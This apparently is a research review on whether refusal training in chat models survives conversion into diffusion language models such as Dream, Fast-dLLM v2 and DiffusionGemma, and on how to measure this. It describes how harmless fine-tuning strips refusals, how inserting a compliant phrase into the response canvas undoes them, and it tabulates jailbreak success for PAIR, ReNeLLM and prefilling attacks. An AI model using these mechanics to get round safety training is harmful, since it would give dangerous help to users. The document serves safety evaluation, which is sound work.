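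Their explanation fits the shallow-alignment account. At the first position of the response, they translated each layer's hidden state into vocabulary scores and compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliant one. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the layers, but the compliant signal rose higher. Replacing the final layer's state with the one from before fine-tuning restored 96.9 per cent of the lost refusal margin. The fine-tuned model apparently still represents the request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that into a refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the harmful-response rate back to zero after the 100-example run, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn what a harmful request is.

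### Changing the attention pattern

When an autoregressive chat model refuses a harmful prompt, it predicts the first word of the refusal from the hidden state at the prompt's last position. Fully two-way attention changes how the model computes that state, because every prompt token can now attend to the mask tokens after it, which were not part of the source model's training.

Block designs can avoid this. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, DiffusionGemma processes the prompt with the causal attention of its source model, Gemma 4, and uses two-way attention only within the 256-token canvas. At the start of conversion, its hidden states for a harmful prompt are therefore identical to Gemma 4's. Nobody can test for refusals at this point, because the model can't denoise text until it has had some training.

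The larger worry is that the shortcut may need left-to-right generation to work. An autoregressive model writes its opening first, and the rest of the response follows from it. A diffusion model could fill in "Step 1" in the middle of the response while the opening is still blank. The opening would then have to fit the text already there, and "Sure, here is how" fits better than "I cannot". The inherited safety training would offer little protection, because the source model was never trained to refuse when part of a harmful answer was already written.

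However, converted models fill the canvas mostly from left to right, as dQwen3.5's measurements showed, and Dream seems to have kept this tendency from the autoregressive model it was converted from. *MDPO* (2025) compared Dream with LLaDA on mathematics problems and found that Dream is most confident about the earliest blanks, whereas LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, is confident at both ends of the response. A sampler that keeps the most confident predictions will therefore tend to fill in the start of Dream's response first.

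In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortcut directly in the instruction-tuned versions of Dream and LLaDA. On harmful prompts, "sorry" and "can't" became the model's top prediction mostly within the first 8 per cent of denoising steps and the first 2 to 8 per cent of positions. They then repeated the prefix experiment for diffusion, writing a fixed phrase into a blank 128-token response before the first denoising step and varying its position. They used the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge the responses to harmful requests from the StrongREJECT set.

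| Model and inserted phrase | No phrase | Phrase at the start | A quarter of the way in | Three quarters of the way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 35.8 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA-Base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 35.1 | 41.9 |
| Dream-Instruct, compliance | 1.9 | 74.1 | 20.5 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA-Instruct, compliance | 1.3 | 93.9 | 51.1 | 29.7 |

*Harmful-response rate in per cent, from the measurements of Wang and colleagues.*

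The shortcut clearly exists in diffusion models. Starting the response with a refusal makes an untrained base model look fairly safe, and starting it with a compliant phrase undoes most of an instruction-tuned model's refusals. The phrase has less effect the later it appears, but it still has some effect in the middle, which has no counterpart in autoregressive generation. Dream-Instruct, the converted model, depends more on the opening than LLaDA-Instruct, which was trained from scratch. A compliant phrase three quarters of the way through the response hardly affects Dream-Instruct but raises LLaDA-Instruct's rate to nearly 30 per cent.

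This is indirect evidence that refusals survive conversion, at least for direct requests, where nothing forces text into the middle of the canvas. It is indirect because Dream-Instruct did not inherit its refusals. The experiment shows that a converted model can hold a refusal in its opening positions. Apart from any effect of the sampler, whether a model keeps the refusals it had before conversion depends on the training that follows.

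### Long training on general text

Conversion trains on far more tokens than the fine-tuning runs that destroyed refusals. If an Alpaca example has about 100 tokens, the 100-example run processed some 50,000 tokens over five passes, and the 5,000-example run about 2.5 million. Fast-dLLM v2's conversion used about a billion tokens, and Dream's used 580 billion, over 200,000 times as many as the larger Alpaca run. The gap in weight updates is smaller, with 1,250 for the larger Alpaca run and 2,500 for Fast-dLLM v2.

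With full fine-tuning, the loss of refusals came almost at once and then levelled off: 5,000 examples did no more damage than 100. If the loss were proportional to the amount of training, no refusals would survive conversion. Every conversion involves far more training than the amount at which harmless data can remove refusals, so the token count alone is little help in predicting whether a given conversion will remove them. The learning rate and the content of the text probably matter more.

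Training on general text may weaken refusals less per token than training on Alpaca. Web pages and code contain few exchanges in which a user asks for something and the assistant complies, so they rarely train the model to open with an answer. Any loss of refusals would be only a side effect. The experiments above do not isolate the effect of general text, because they all used instruction or task data.

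Dream and DiffuLLaMA trained on general text, but they started from models that had no trained refusals to lose. Fast-dLLM v2 and FLUID trained only on instruction data. The worst case would be converting a chat model by training it on hundreds of billions of tokens of web text. This has not happened so far, unless DiffusionGemma's undisclosed data fits that description.

Some of what the source model learned survives a long conversion. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much the hidden state changes from each layer to the next. Dream's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's even after 580 billion tokens of training, while LLaDA's looked quite different, with early layers that changed the state very little.

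The evidence from individual pathways is weaker. Kong and colleagues compared the 1,000 most influential internal connections in each source model with those in its converted version. On the two tasks that depend mainly on preceding text, the overlap scores work out to about 100 to 450 shared connections. This is many more than the 16 that Qwen2.5 and Dream shared on an arithmetic puzzle, but more than half of each list still changed.

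Neither result shows much about refusals. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models also kept their internal refusal signal but still answered most harmful requests. A converted model could closely resemble its source in all but the last few layers and no longer refuse.

One conversion method might protect the vulnerable part of the model. Peng and colleagues froze the embeddings and the feed-forward blocks (the layers between the attention layers) during conversion without losing quality on code. Guo and colleagues found the sharpest safety-related change after harmless fine-tuning in the feed-forward blocks of the final layers. Freezing those blocks would keep their weights unchanged, although the attention layers that feed them would still change. Peng and colleagues did not test refusals.

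### Instruction data with few refusals

Instruction fine-tuning is the conversion stage most like the experiments with harmless data, and Fast-dLLM v2 was converted entirely this way. Its 7-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model whose harmful-response rate rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

Fast-dLLM v2 may have lost less of its refusal behavior because one in a thousand of its training examples concerned safety. If examples average 1,000 tokens, a billion tokens would contain around a million examples, including a thousand about safety. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples to restore refusals after training on 5,000 harmless ones, though they added the safety examples afterwards instead of mixing them in.

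FLUID's developers used LoRA, which prevented nearly all the damage at 100 examples in the table above. At 5,000 examples, LoRA protected Llama much less and Qwen slightly less, and FLUID's training set was far larger than that. FLUID's best protection is probably that it was trained on its source model's own answers, including any refusals.

The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) pairs harmless prompts that a model at first refuses with helpful answers, and studies when the resulting shift towards compliance carries over to harmful requests. Tulu 3 has similar prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, but it also includes real refusals. A developer who kept these prompts but filtered out the refusals would be training the model to comply with requests that look harmful.

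The denoising objective may soften the effect of harmless data on the opening. In next-token training, every example makes the model predict the first word of the response from the prompt alone. In masked diffusion, other words of the response are usually visible, and they give the opening away. If the masking rate t is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that all N tokens of a block are blank is

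$$\int_0^1 t^N\,dt = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

which is about 3 per cent for a block of 32. Yet a blank block is exactly what the model faces when it starts to answer a user. Harmless data should therefore put less pressure on the link between prompt and opening than it does in an autoregressive model. Refusal examples would be weakened in the same way, so a converted model could be slower both to lose refusals and to learn them. No one has tested this prediction.

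Training can continue after the conversion. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, fine-tunes all the weights of the finished 1.5-billion-parameter Fast-dLLM v2 for another 200 steps on code and mathematics. That is eight times as many updates as in the 100-example Alpaca run, and it would be enough to change a refusal rate measured on the original release.

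### Reinforcement learning for quality and speed

DiffusionGemma's second stage, which combined reinforcement learning with speed training, raised the average score on two hard benchmarks by 10 points and increased the number of tokens per run of the network from 5 to nearly 20.

The reward can reinforce refusals only if the prompts include harmful requests and the scoring favours declining them. Without such requests, it does not directly reinforce refusals, and rewarding helpfulness could make the model more likely to answer borderline requests. The data that DiffusionGemma's developers adapted from Gemma 4 may or may not include harmful requests.

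During the speed training, the model generates responses with many denoising steps and learns to reach the same quality in fewer, so it should copy whatever refusals it still produces with many steps. It can't copy refusals that the earlier fine-tuning removed, because the reference responses come from the converted model, not from Gemma 4.

This stage also makes the model steadily more certain of its predictions. If the model refuses a harmful prompt nine times out of ten, greater certainty would probably make it refuse almost every time, but if it usually answers a prompt, its occasional refusals could disappear. The stage may therefore widen the gap between prompts the model reliably refuses and those it does not, possibly without changing the average refusal rate.

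## How to test whether refusals survived

The basic test is to run the source and converted models on the same prompts and compare how often each refuses. Conversion also changes a model's wording, fluency and sampling method, any of which can change the measured refusal rate even if the model is as inclined to refuse as before. A good comparison therefore holds these constant or measures them separately.

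### Choosing the prompts

The test needs harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary tasks.

Direct harmful requests are the natural place to start, because a model that has lost its refusals will answer them without any attack. Among public benchmarks, HarmBench has 400 such requests and StrongREJECT has 313. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) recommends keeping to content that nearly all developers consider harmful, and points out that AdvBench, another popular set, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries.

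Copyright requests, a quarter of HarmBench, cause similar trouble. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to chat models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers fell into the same category (refusal, partial help or compliance) for 89 per cent of the copyright requests, but for none of the self-harm requests. Copyright results are better reported separately.

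Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are used to test for over-refusal. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. XSTest, the best-known set, has 250 of these prompts, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" *Safety for Whom?* (2026) sorts such prompts into types that include words with two meanings, figurative language, harmless targets, harmless contexts and requests for definitions. Larger sets exist, but Beyer and colleagues warn that some contain ambiguous prompts, such as a request for an email resembling a phishing attempt, which a careful model might reasonably decline. *DoubtProbe* (2026) gives a workable scoring rule that counts a reply as a refusal if it withholds the harmless help, and as an answer if it gives useful help, even with cautions.

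The harmless look-alikes also help explain why a model refuses fewer harmful requests after conversion. Suppose refusals of harmful requests fall from 95 to 85 per cent. If refusals of look-alikes also fall, from 20 to 5 per cent, the model has become more willing to answer requests in general. If they rise from 20 to 30 per cent, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

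Ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and IFEval, test whether the converted model still understands requests. Good scores on them don't show that refusals survived, as Guo and colleagues' Qwen run showed.

### Fixing the sampler

A diffusion model has more sampler settings than an autoregressive one. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* recommends at most 48 denoising steps for each block of 256 tokens, a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over those steps, and separate thresholds for accepting tokens and for stopping early. The step limit can change the result of a refusal test. After the first stage of its conversion, DiffusionGemma often fell into loops of repeated tokens when limited to 48 steps, and it kept improving up to 192. Testing that checkpoint's refusals at 48 steps would partly have measured its tendency to loop.

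The source model's decoding settings also affect the comparison. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven autoregressive chat models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and with sampling at a temperature of 2.0. On average, sampling preserved only 91.9 per cent of the greedy refusals. A tester who ran the source model greedily and the converted model at a high temperature could mistake the effect of sampling for damage from conversion.

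The source and converted models have no strictly equivalent sampling settings, because temperature acts on one next-token prediction at a time in the source and on many simultaneous predictions in the converted model. A reasonable compromise is to test each model at its recommended settings, which most users will encounter, and then repeat the test with as little randomness as each model allows. Even then, DiffusionGemma's answers can still vary, because every block starts from random tokens.

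The tester also has to decide how long responses can be. Howard and colleagues stopped them at 128 tokens, and other safety tests stop at 256 or 512. Beyer and colleagues argue for letting each model finish its answer, as it would for a real user. That seems especially sensible for a model that can write the parts of a block out of order.

### Three arms for models with two modes

Some converted models can still write from left to right. DiffusionGemma has the same transformer architecture as Gemma 4, so its weights can run in the original autoregressive setup. This makes it possible to test three arms on the same prompts: the source model, the converted weights in autoregressive mode, and the converted weights in diffusion mode. If R is the refusal rate in each arm, the total change splits into two parts:

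$$R_{\text{diffusion}} - R_{\text{source}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{AR}} - R_{\text{source}})}_{\text{training effect}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{diffusion}} - R_{\text{AR}})}_{\text{sampler effect}}$$

The training effect is the difference in refusals between two sets of weights that generate text the same way, and the sampler effect is the difference between two ways of generating text from the same weights.

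DiffusionGemma's developers published such a comparison for ability. On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemma 4 scored 88.3 when it could reason at length before answering. The converted weights scored 84.2 in autoregressive mode and 69.1 in diffusion mode. Of the 19.2 points lost, 4.1 came from training and 15.1 from the sampler. With reasoning switched off, the scores were 80.0, 57.5 and 50.8, so 22.5 points were lost to training and 6.7 to the sampler. Whether training or the sampler causes more of the loss can depend on whether reasoning is on, so a refusal test should cover both settings.

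The "sampler effect" includes every difference between the two modes. In diffusion mode the model reads noisy text, attends in both directions within a block and predicts many tokens at once, and changing the number of steps alters only part of this. The training effect is also hard to interpret, because a low refusal rate in autoregressive mode might mean that the converted model has become worse at generating text in that mode generally. Running the ordinary tasks in that arm would reveal this. A fourth arm, the source weights in diffusion mode, would show whether the two effects interact, but it isn't available because Gemma 4 cannot denoise text before the conversion training.

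The training effect also mixes the new objective with the new data, but a control like Fast-dLLM v2's can separate them. Fu, Whalen and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) ran a similar control in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* for a model that writes in both modes. They fine-tuned two versions on 45 billion tokens, one with only a next-token loss and one with a denoising loss added. In autoregressive mode, adding the denoising loss raised the average over ten benchmarks from 63.2 to 63.6, though IFEval fell by 3 points. Both versions derive from a base checkpoint, so refusal tests on them would show only whether the denoising loss interferes with refusals taught later.

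Some systems combine autoregressive and diffusion generation, which can make the test meaningless. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups*, a 2026 paper on discrete diffusion, keeps the original autoregressive weights unchanged and adds a small set of diffusion weights that only draft text for the original weights to accept or reject. The output follows the original model, so its refusals survive by design. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion has a similar mode, and testing refusals in that mode would reveal little about diffusion.

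Dream, which was trained with attention open in both directions, has no ordinary autoregressive mode. For a model like this, a tester can measure the total change but cannot split it in this way.

### Keyword lists and judges

Searching for refusal phrases is the fastest way to score responses and takes almost no compute. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases, and counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of them and is at least ten characters long. This method misses refusals in unusual wording, and it counts an answer as a refusal if the answer includes "I'm sorry" before the instructions.

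These errors differ between models. Howard and colleagues checked the openings of greedy responses against a list of refusal phrases, extended for each model. The check missed 2.5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and 20.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's. Most of the missed refusals opened with a deflection, an objection or a phrase outside the list. If conversion changed how a model usually declines, a keyword list could show a large drop in refusals where there was none.

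A test should judge refusals only by the finished text, because a refusal word that appears briefly during denoising is weak evidence of a refusal. Wang and colleagues found refusal words among Dream's candidate tokens in at least 96 per cent of both safe and unsafe responses. In LLaDA, refusal words lasted about 21 steps on average in safe answers and 7 in unsafe ones.

Treating every response that isn't a refusal as harmful causes a larger error. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an evolutionary search to find jailbreaks for four generations of Google's Gemma models. The first version of the study counted every non-refusal as a success, and the second also required the judge to find the response harmful. The success rate fell from 68.7 to 33.7 per cent for Gemma 3 and from 33.9 to 12.3 per cent for Gemma 4. The old count overstated success two-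 to threefold across the four generations, and six- to sixteenfold when Mitra replayed attacks built for one generation on another. The ranking of the generations stayed the same, but the ranking of a source model and its conversion might not, because conversion could greatly increase the number of confused or evasive answers.

Replacing the keyword list with a language model does not help if the model's instructions still count every response that doesn't refuse as a successful attack. Under the HarmBench instructions in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), the judge marks an attack as successful if the response "does not clearly refuse". The judge in *Style Over Substance* (2026) instead assesses both whether the response declines the request and whether it contains usable harmful content. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports refusals and unsafe responses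 separately. Tests of converted models need both numbers, because refusals can disappear without any increase in harmful responses.

| Response to a harmful request | Keyword list | Harm judge | Did the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines in words missing from the list | harmful | safe | yes |
| Apologises, then gives instructions | refusal | harmful | no |
| Gives vague or wrong instructions | harmful | often safe | no |
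| Repeats a phrase or writes nonsense | harmful | usually safe | impossible to tell |

*Typical labels under each scoring method.*

Judges also make mistakes, and estimates of how often vary widely. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama-Guard-3-8B, the judge that Wang and colleagues also used, with human raters on 97 responses. The judge and the raters agreed on 94.8 per cent, and in all five disagreements the judge called a safe response harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results for four judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses. The HarmBench judge was right about only 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58 per cent of Gemma-27B's. These cases are unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Most responses in a direct-request test are plain refusals,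 which judges label much more accurately.

The more worrying result for conversions is that accuracy depended on which model wrote the response. Let p be the true rate of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$m = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose the source and the converted model both give harmful answers 2 per cent of the time, and the judge catches 95 per cent of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the source's safe answers and 6 per cent of the converted model's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The measured rates of harmful answers are then 2.9 and 7.8 per cent, and the judge's errors account for the whole gap.

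Beyer and colleagues found that automated scoring had exaggerated the difference between two chatbots, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a published comparison. On 313 harmful prompts, automated scoring rated 87.5 per cent of o1's responses safe, against 78.9 per cent of Claude's (p ≈ 0.004). Human scoring gave 92 and 90 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.38). Even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, the gap between two popular judges' scores varied by up to 24 points.

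Adding more judges gives limited protection against grading errors, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. It is better to check about 100 responses by hand, as Beyer and colleagues recommend. For a conversion, the sample should come from every arm and include responses the judge called safe, and the raters shouldn't know which model wrote each response.

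### Garbled and weak answers

A model that can no longer write a coherent answer will rarely give a harmful one. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0 per cent, at the highest temperature in the study, and suggested that the text may have become too incoherent to be useful. A converted model that uses too few denoising steps could seem safe for the same reason. DiffusionGemma's developers report that the finished model still occasionally gets stuck repeating a word.

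Howard and colleagues ran a separate detector for repetitive or nonsensical text and did not count such outputs as preserved refusals. With Llama-3.1-8B's standard sampling settings, the detector flagged 70.5 per cent of responses at a temperature of 1.5.

Willingness to comply is a better test of whether refusals survived than the usefulness of the answer. A converted model that has become worse at chemistry might try to explain how to make a poison and get it wrong. A judge that looks for usable instructions could call that answer safe, even though the model no longer refuses. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged willingness, so they counted instructions that would fail in practice as harmful. The usefulness of the instructions matters for estimating how much damage the model could do.

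The simplest method is to sort every response into one of four groups: refusals, harmful answers, other coherent answers and garbled text. Suppose the source model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 3 per cent harmfully, while the converted model refuses 80 per cent and also answers 3 per cent harmfully. The harmful-response rate would be the same, but other coherent answers and garbled text would have replaced 15 points of refusals.

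### Templates and relatives

Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which puts special markers around the user's message and the model's reply. Developers may change the template during conversion or fine-tune on data that uses a different one. Running the converted model with the source's template may then test it on a format it was not trained on. Omitting the template can make a chat model behave more like a base model, which would make the source look less safe than it is.

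Small differences in prompt format can have large effects. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two reasonable templates, and it succeeded on 77 per cent of prompts with one and 85 per cent with the other. Without a system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), it succeeded on 47 per cent. Direct requests may be less sensitive to format than these jailbreaks, but it is still safer to give each model its own template, use the same system message for both, and print a few complete inputs to check that the template's markers are in place.

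The source must also be the exact checkpoint the developers converted. For DiffusionGemma, that is the post-trained Gemma 4 26B A4B. Mitra's Gemma 4 results come from the 31-billion-parameter version, so they can't serve as its baseline. For Dream, the source is the base Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint, not the Instruct version.

### How many prompts are enough

Small tests cannot support strong claims about rare events. If a model gives no harmful answers to n prompts, the highest true rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

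$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model refuses all 60 harmful prompts in a test, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate at which it answers such prompts is 4.9 per cent. A model that answers one harmful request in 25 would refuse all 60 about 9 per cent of the time.

Detecting a difference takes more. With separate sets of prompts for the two models, the usual estimate of the number needed for each is

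$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true harmful-response rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 2 per cent rate from a 7 per cent rate takes about 270 prompts per model. Distinguishing 2 per cent from 4 per cent takes about 1,140, which is more than HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain combined.

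Using the same prompts for both models can reduce the number of prompts needed, because only prompts on which the two models behave differently provide evidence of a change. If six prompts change from refusal to harmful answer and none change the other way, the probability of all six changing in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. Five such prompts would not quite reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. In the best case, where the converted model answers everything the source answered plus another 5 per cent of the prompts, about 160 prompts are enough to detect the rise from 2 to 7 per cent.

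Some prompts will get different labels from one run to the next, even without a conversion. Larsen ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which Fast-dLLM v2 was converted, with five random seeds at each temperature. The label changed at least once for 9.2 per cent of prompts at a temperature of 0 and for 22.8 per cent at 1.0. Part of this came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to the same response. Comparing two runs of the source model shows how much change to expect from noise alone.

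Several samples per prompt give a steadier estimate. Larsen recommends one for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Five samples from each of 60 prompts give less information than one sample from each of 300 independent prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. Testers should also distinguish the share of all samples that are harmful from the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful sample. In Howard and colleagues' tests at a temperature of 2.0, between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries, depending on the model.

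Over-refusal tests have the same limits. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, o1 answered 92.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 88.8 per cent. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a gap this size could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) compared DiffusionGemma with the correct Gemma 4 checkpoint on about 30 prompts per task and found similar accuracy, but cautions that the test was too small to rule out moderate differences. A developer who wants to claim that refusals survived should decide before testing how large a loss is acceptable, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that limit.

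## Measured refusals in Dream and other Qwen-derived models

In tests by four research teams, the unmodified Dream-Instruct gave harmful answers to between 0 and 1.9 per cent of direct harmful requests. Dream's developers converted a base checkpoint, though, so these rates don't show where the model learned to refuse. Fast-dLLM v2 is a much better test of whether refusals survive conversion, because its developers started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the one published comparison, it gave harmful answers about as often as its source (7.0 against 8.0 per cent).

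### Direct requests

Most of these figures come from papers about attacks or defences, which measured the unmodified models as a baseline. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) tests Dream, LLaDA and Fast-dLLM v2 alongside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) develops a form of safety training for diffusion models and tests models with and without it. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether generating text by diffusion makes a model harder to jailbreak. The table also includes the rates that Wang and colleagues measured before they inserted any phrase into the response.

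| Prompts | Judge | Sampler settings | Dream-Instruct | LLaDA-Instruct | Other models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, 313 | Llama-Guard-3-8B | not given with the results | 1.9 | 2.6 | Fast-dLLM v2 7B: 7.0; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: 8.0 | Dumitrescu and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT, 313 | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 128 tokens | 1.9 | 1.3 | | Wang and colleagues |
| HarmBench, first 160 | not named | 512 tokens, most confident predictions kept | 0.2 | 14.6 | Qwen2.5-7B: 2.5; Llama-3.1-8B: 5.0 | Jeung and colleagues |
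| HarmBench, all 400 | a fine-tuned Llama model | 128 tokens, 32 steps | 1 | 22 | | He and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench, 100 | GPT-4o | 128 tokens, 32 steps | 0 | 15 | | He and colleagues |

*Harmful-response rate in per cent, direct requests only.*

Dream's rates each reflect only a few answers. On StrongREJECT, 1.9 per cent is six prompts out of 313. The 0.2 per cent from Jeung and colleagues is an average over three runs of 160 prompts, or one harmful answer in 480.

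He and colleagues also had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 (the model declined or steered towards something acceptable) to 5 (it fully complied). Dream averaged 1.00 on JailbreakBench, so all 100 of its answers received the lowest score. This is the closest figure in these papers to a true refusal rate, but a perfect result on 100 prompts is still compatible with a harmful-response rate of up to 3 per cent.

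Both teams that tested Dream and Qwen2.5 side by side found fewer harmful answers from Dream. Dumitrescu and colleagues counted six from Dream and 25 from Qwen2.5, a far larger difference than chance would explain. Jeung and colleagues label their Qwen model "Qwen-2.5-7B", which doesn't show whether it was the instruction-tuned version. It almost certainly was, because a base model would probably have answered most of the harmful requests, and this one answered only four of 160.

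Dumitrescu and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, suggest caution about the six. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 78.5 per cent, LLaDA 73.2 and Dream only 51.8. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, reports 77.5 per cent for the same Dream checkpoint. The settings in the lower-scoring run probably did not suit Dream, and weaker answers may have lowered its harmful-response rate too. Given the other teams' results, this is unlikely to change the conclusion about direct requests.

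### Fast-dLLM v2 and its source

Fast-dLLM v2 gave harmful answers to 22 of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave them to 25. (Dumitrescu and colleagues sometimes shorten the name to Fast-dLLM, but the original Fast-dLLM is a method that speeds up existing models such as LLaDA and Dream without training.) Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change that runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 3. A developer who had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 5 points could therefore say that Fast-dLLM v2 passed for this kind of request.

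The converted model's low rate does not seem to come from a loss of ability, since Fast-dLLM v2 solved 78.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems, almost exactly the same share as its source model.

This is a better outcome than the experiments on harmless fine-tuning suggested. Guo and colleagues made this same Qwen checkpoint answer most harmful requests with only 25 weight updates. Wu and colleagues made a hundred times as many updates and also changed the attention pattern and the objective, but the refusal rate did not change.

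The short conversion may have left most of Qwen's refusals intact, or it may have weakened them while the few safety examples in the training data strengthened them again. Testing Wu and colleagues' control models could show how the data affected refusals without diffusion, but no one has published such a test.

An easier check would be to compare which prompts each model answered. If most of Fast-dLLM v2's 22 harmful answers were to prompts that Qwen also answered, inheritance would be the more likely explanation, because refusals learned afresh from a small set of examples would probably fail on different prompts. If the two lists barely overlapped, the similar totals would be much weaker evidence of inheritance.

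The comparison also uses only one judge and one set of prompts. It counts harmful answers, so it could miss a shift from clear refusals to vague or evasive replies. It covers only direct requests, which are the easiest kind to refuse.

### Why the rates for LLaDA differ so much

Dream's rate barely changes between papers, but LLaDA's ranges from 1.3 to 22 per cent, even though every team tested the same released model. The two lowest figures come from tests that used Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge, and there is good evidence that it counts fewer answers as harmful than other judges do.

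Li and colleagues graded the same models' answers in several ways. Their prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests disguised with tactics real users have tried. Human raters judged a sample of 200 answers per model.

| Model | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Human raters | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 7.8 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| Dream-Instruct | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

*Harmful-response rate in per cent on WildJailbreak, from the measurements of Li and colleagues.*

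Llama-Guard judged about a third as many of LLaDA's answers harmful as GPT-4o-mini did. Part of the gap comes from the judges answering different questions. The human raters asked whether the model tried to refuse, so they counted it as a failure when the model complied but gave nothing dangerous, whereas a safety classifier can reasonably pass such an answer. Llama-Guard erred in the opposite direction in the comparison of 97 responses described earlier, so there is no fixed correction to apply.

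The judge cannot account for the whole spread. Tripling LLaDA's 2.6 per cent on StrongREJECT gives about 8 per cent, well below the 15 and 22 per cent that He and colleagues measured. The prompts probably explain much of the rest. HarmBench includes copyright requests, and a model asked for a song's lyrics may make some up. Judges can easily disagree about such a response, since it is neither a refusal nor very harmful.

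The keyword counts of He and colleagues are consistent with this. Besides using the judge, they searched every answer for 28 phrases typical of refusals and counted an attack as successful if none appeared. On HarmBench, 53 per cent of LLaDA's answers contained none of the phrases, but the judge found only 22 per cent harmful. At least 31 per cent of the answers therefore contained no refusal phrase and were not judged harmful. Dream showed a similar but smaller gap, with 10 per cent of answers lacking a refusal phrase and 1 per cent judged harmful. The phrase list includes "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!", so a full set of harmful instructions containing the word "illegal" would count as a refusal.

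Response length also matters, but it does not explain this gap. Jeung and colleagues found that shorter responses lowered the harmful-response rate under one jailbreak for LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA with preference training. But for LLaDA on direct requests, they measured a rate of 14.6 per cent at 512 tokens, lower than the 22 per cent that He and colleagues measured at 128. Differences in prompts and judges must have outweighed any effect of length.

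Models can therefore be compared reliably only within one paper. Even then, the ranking of Dream and LLaDA depends on the test. They are indistinguishable with StrongREJECT and Llama-Guard, where Dream and LLaDA gave six and eight harmful answers in one paper and six and four in the other. Dream clearly does better on HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

### Jailbreaks written for autoregressive models

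The table below covers only jailbreaks developed for autoregressive models. PAIR, ReNeLLM, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-Turbo automatically reword or disguise a request. Prefilling writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model.

| Jailbreak | Prompts | Dream-Instruct | LLaDA-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | HarmBench, first 160 | 11.0 | 77.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | Jeung and colleagues |
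| ReNeLLM | HarmBench, first 160 | 41.5 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 41.3 | Jeung and colleagues |
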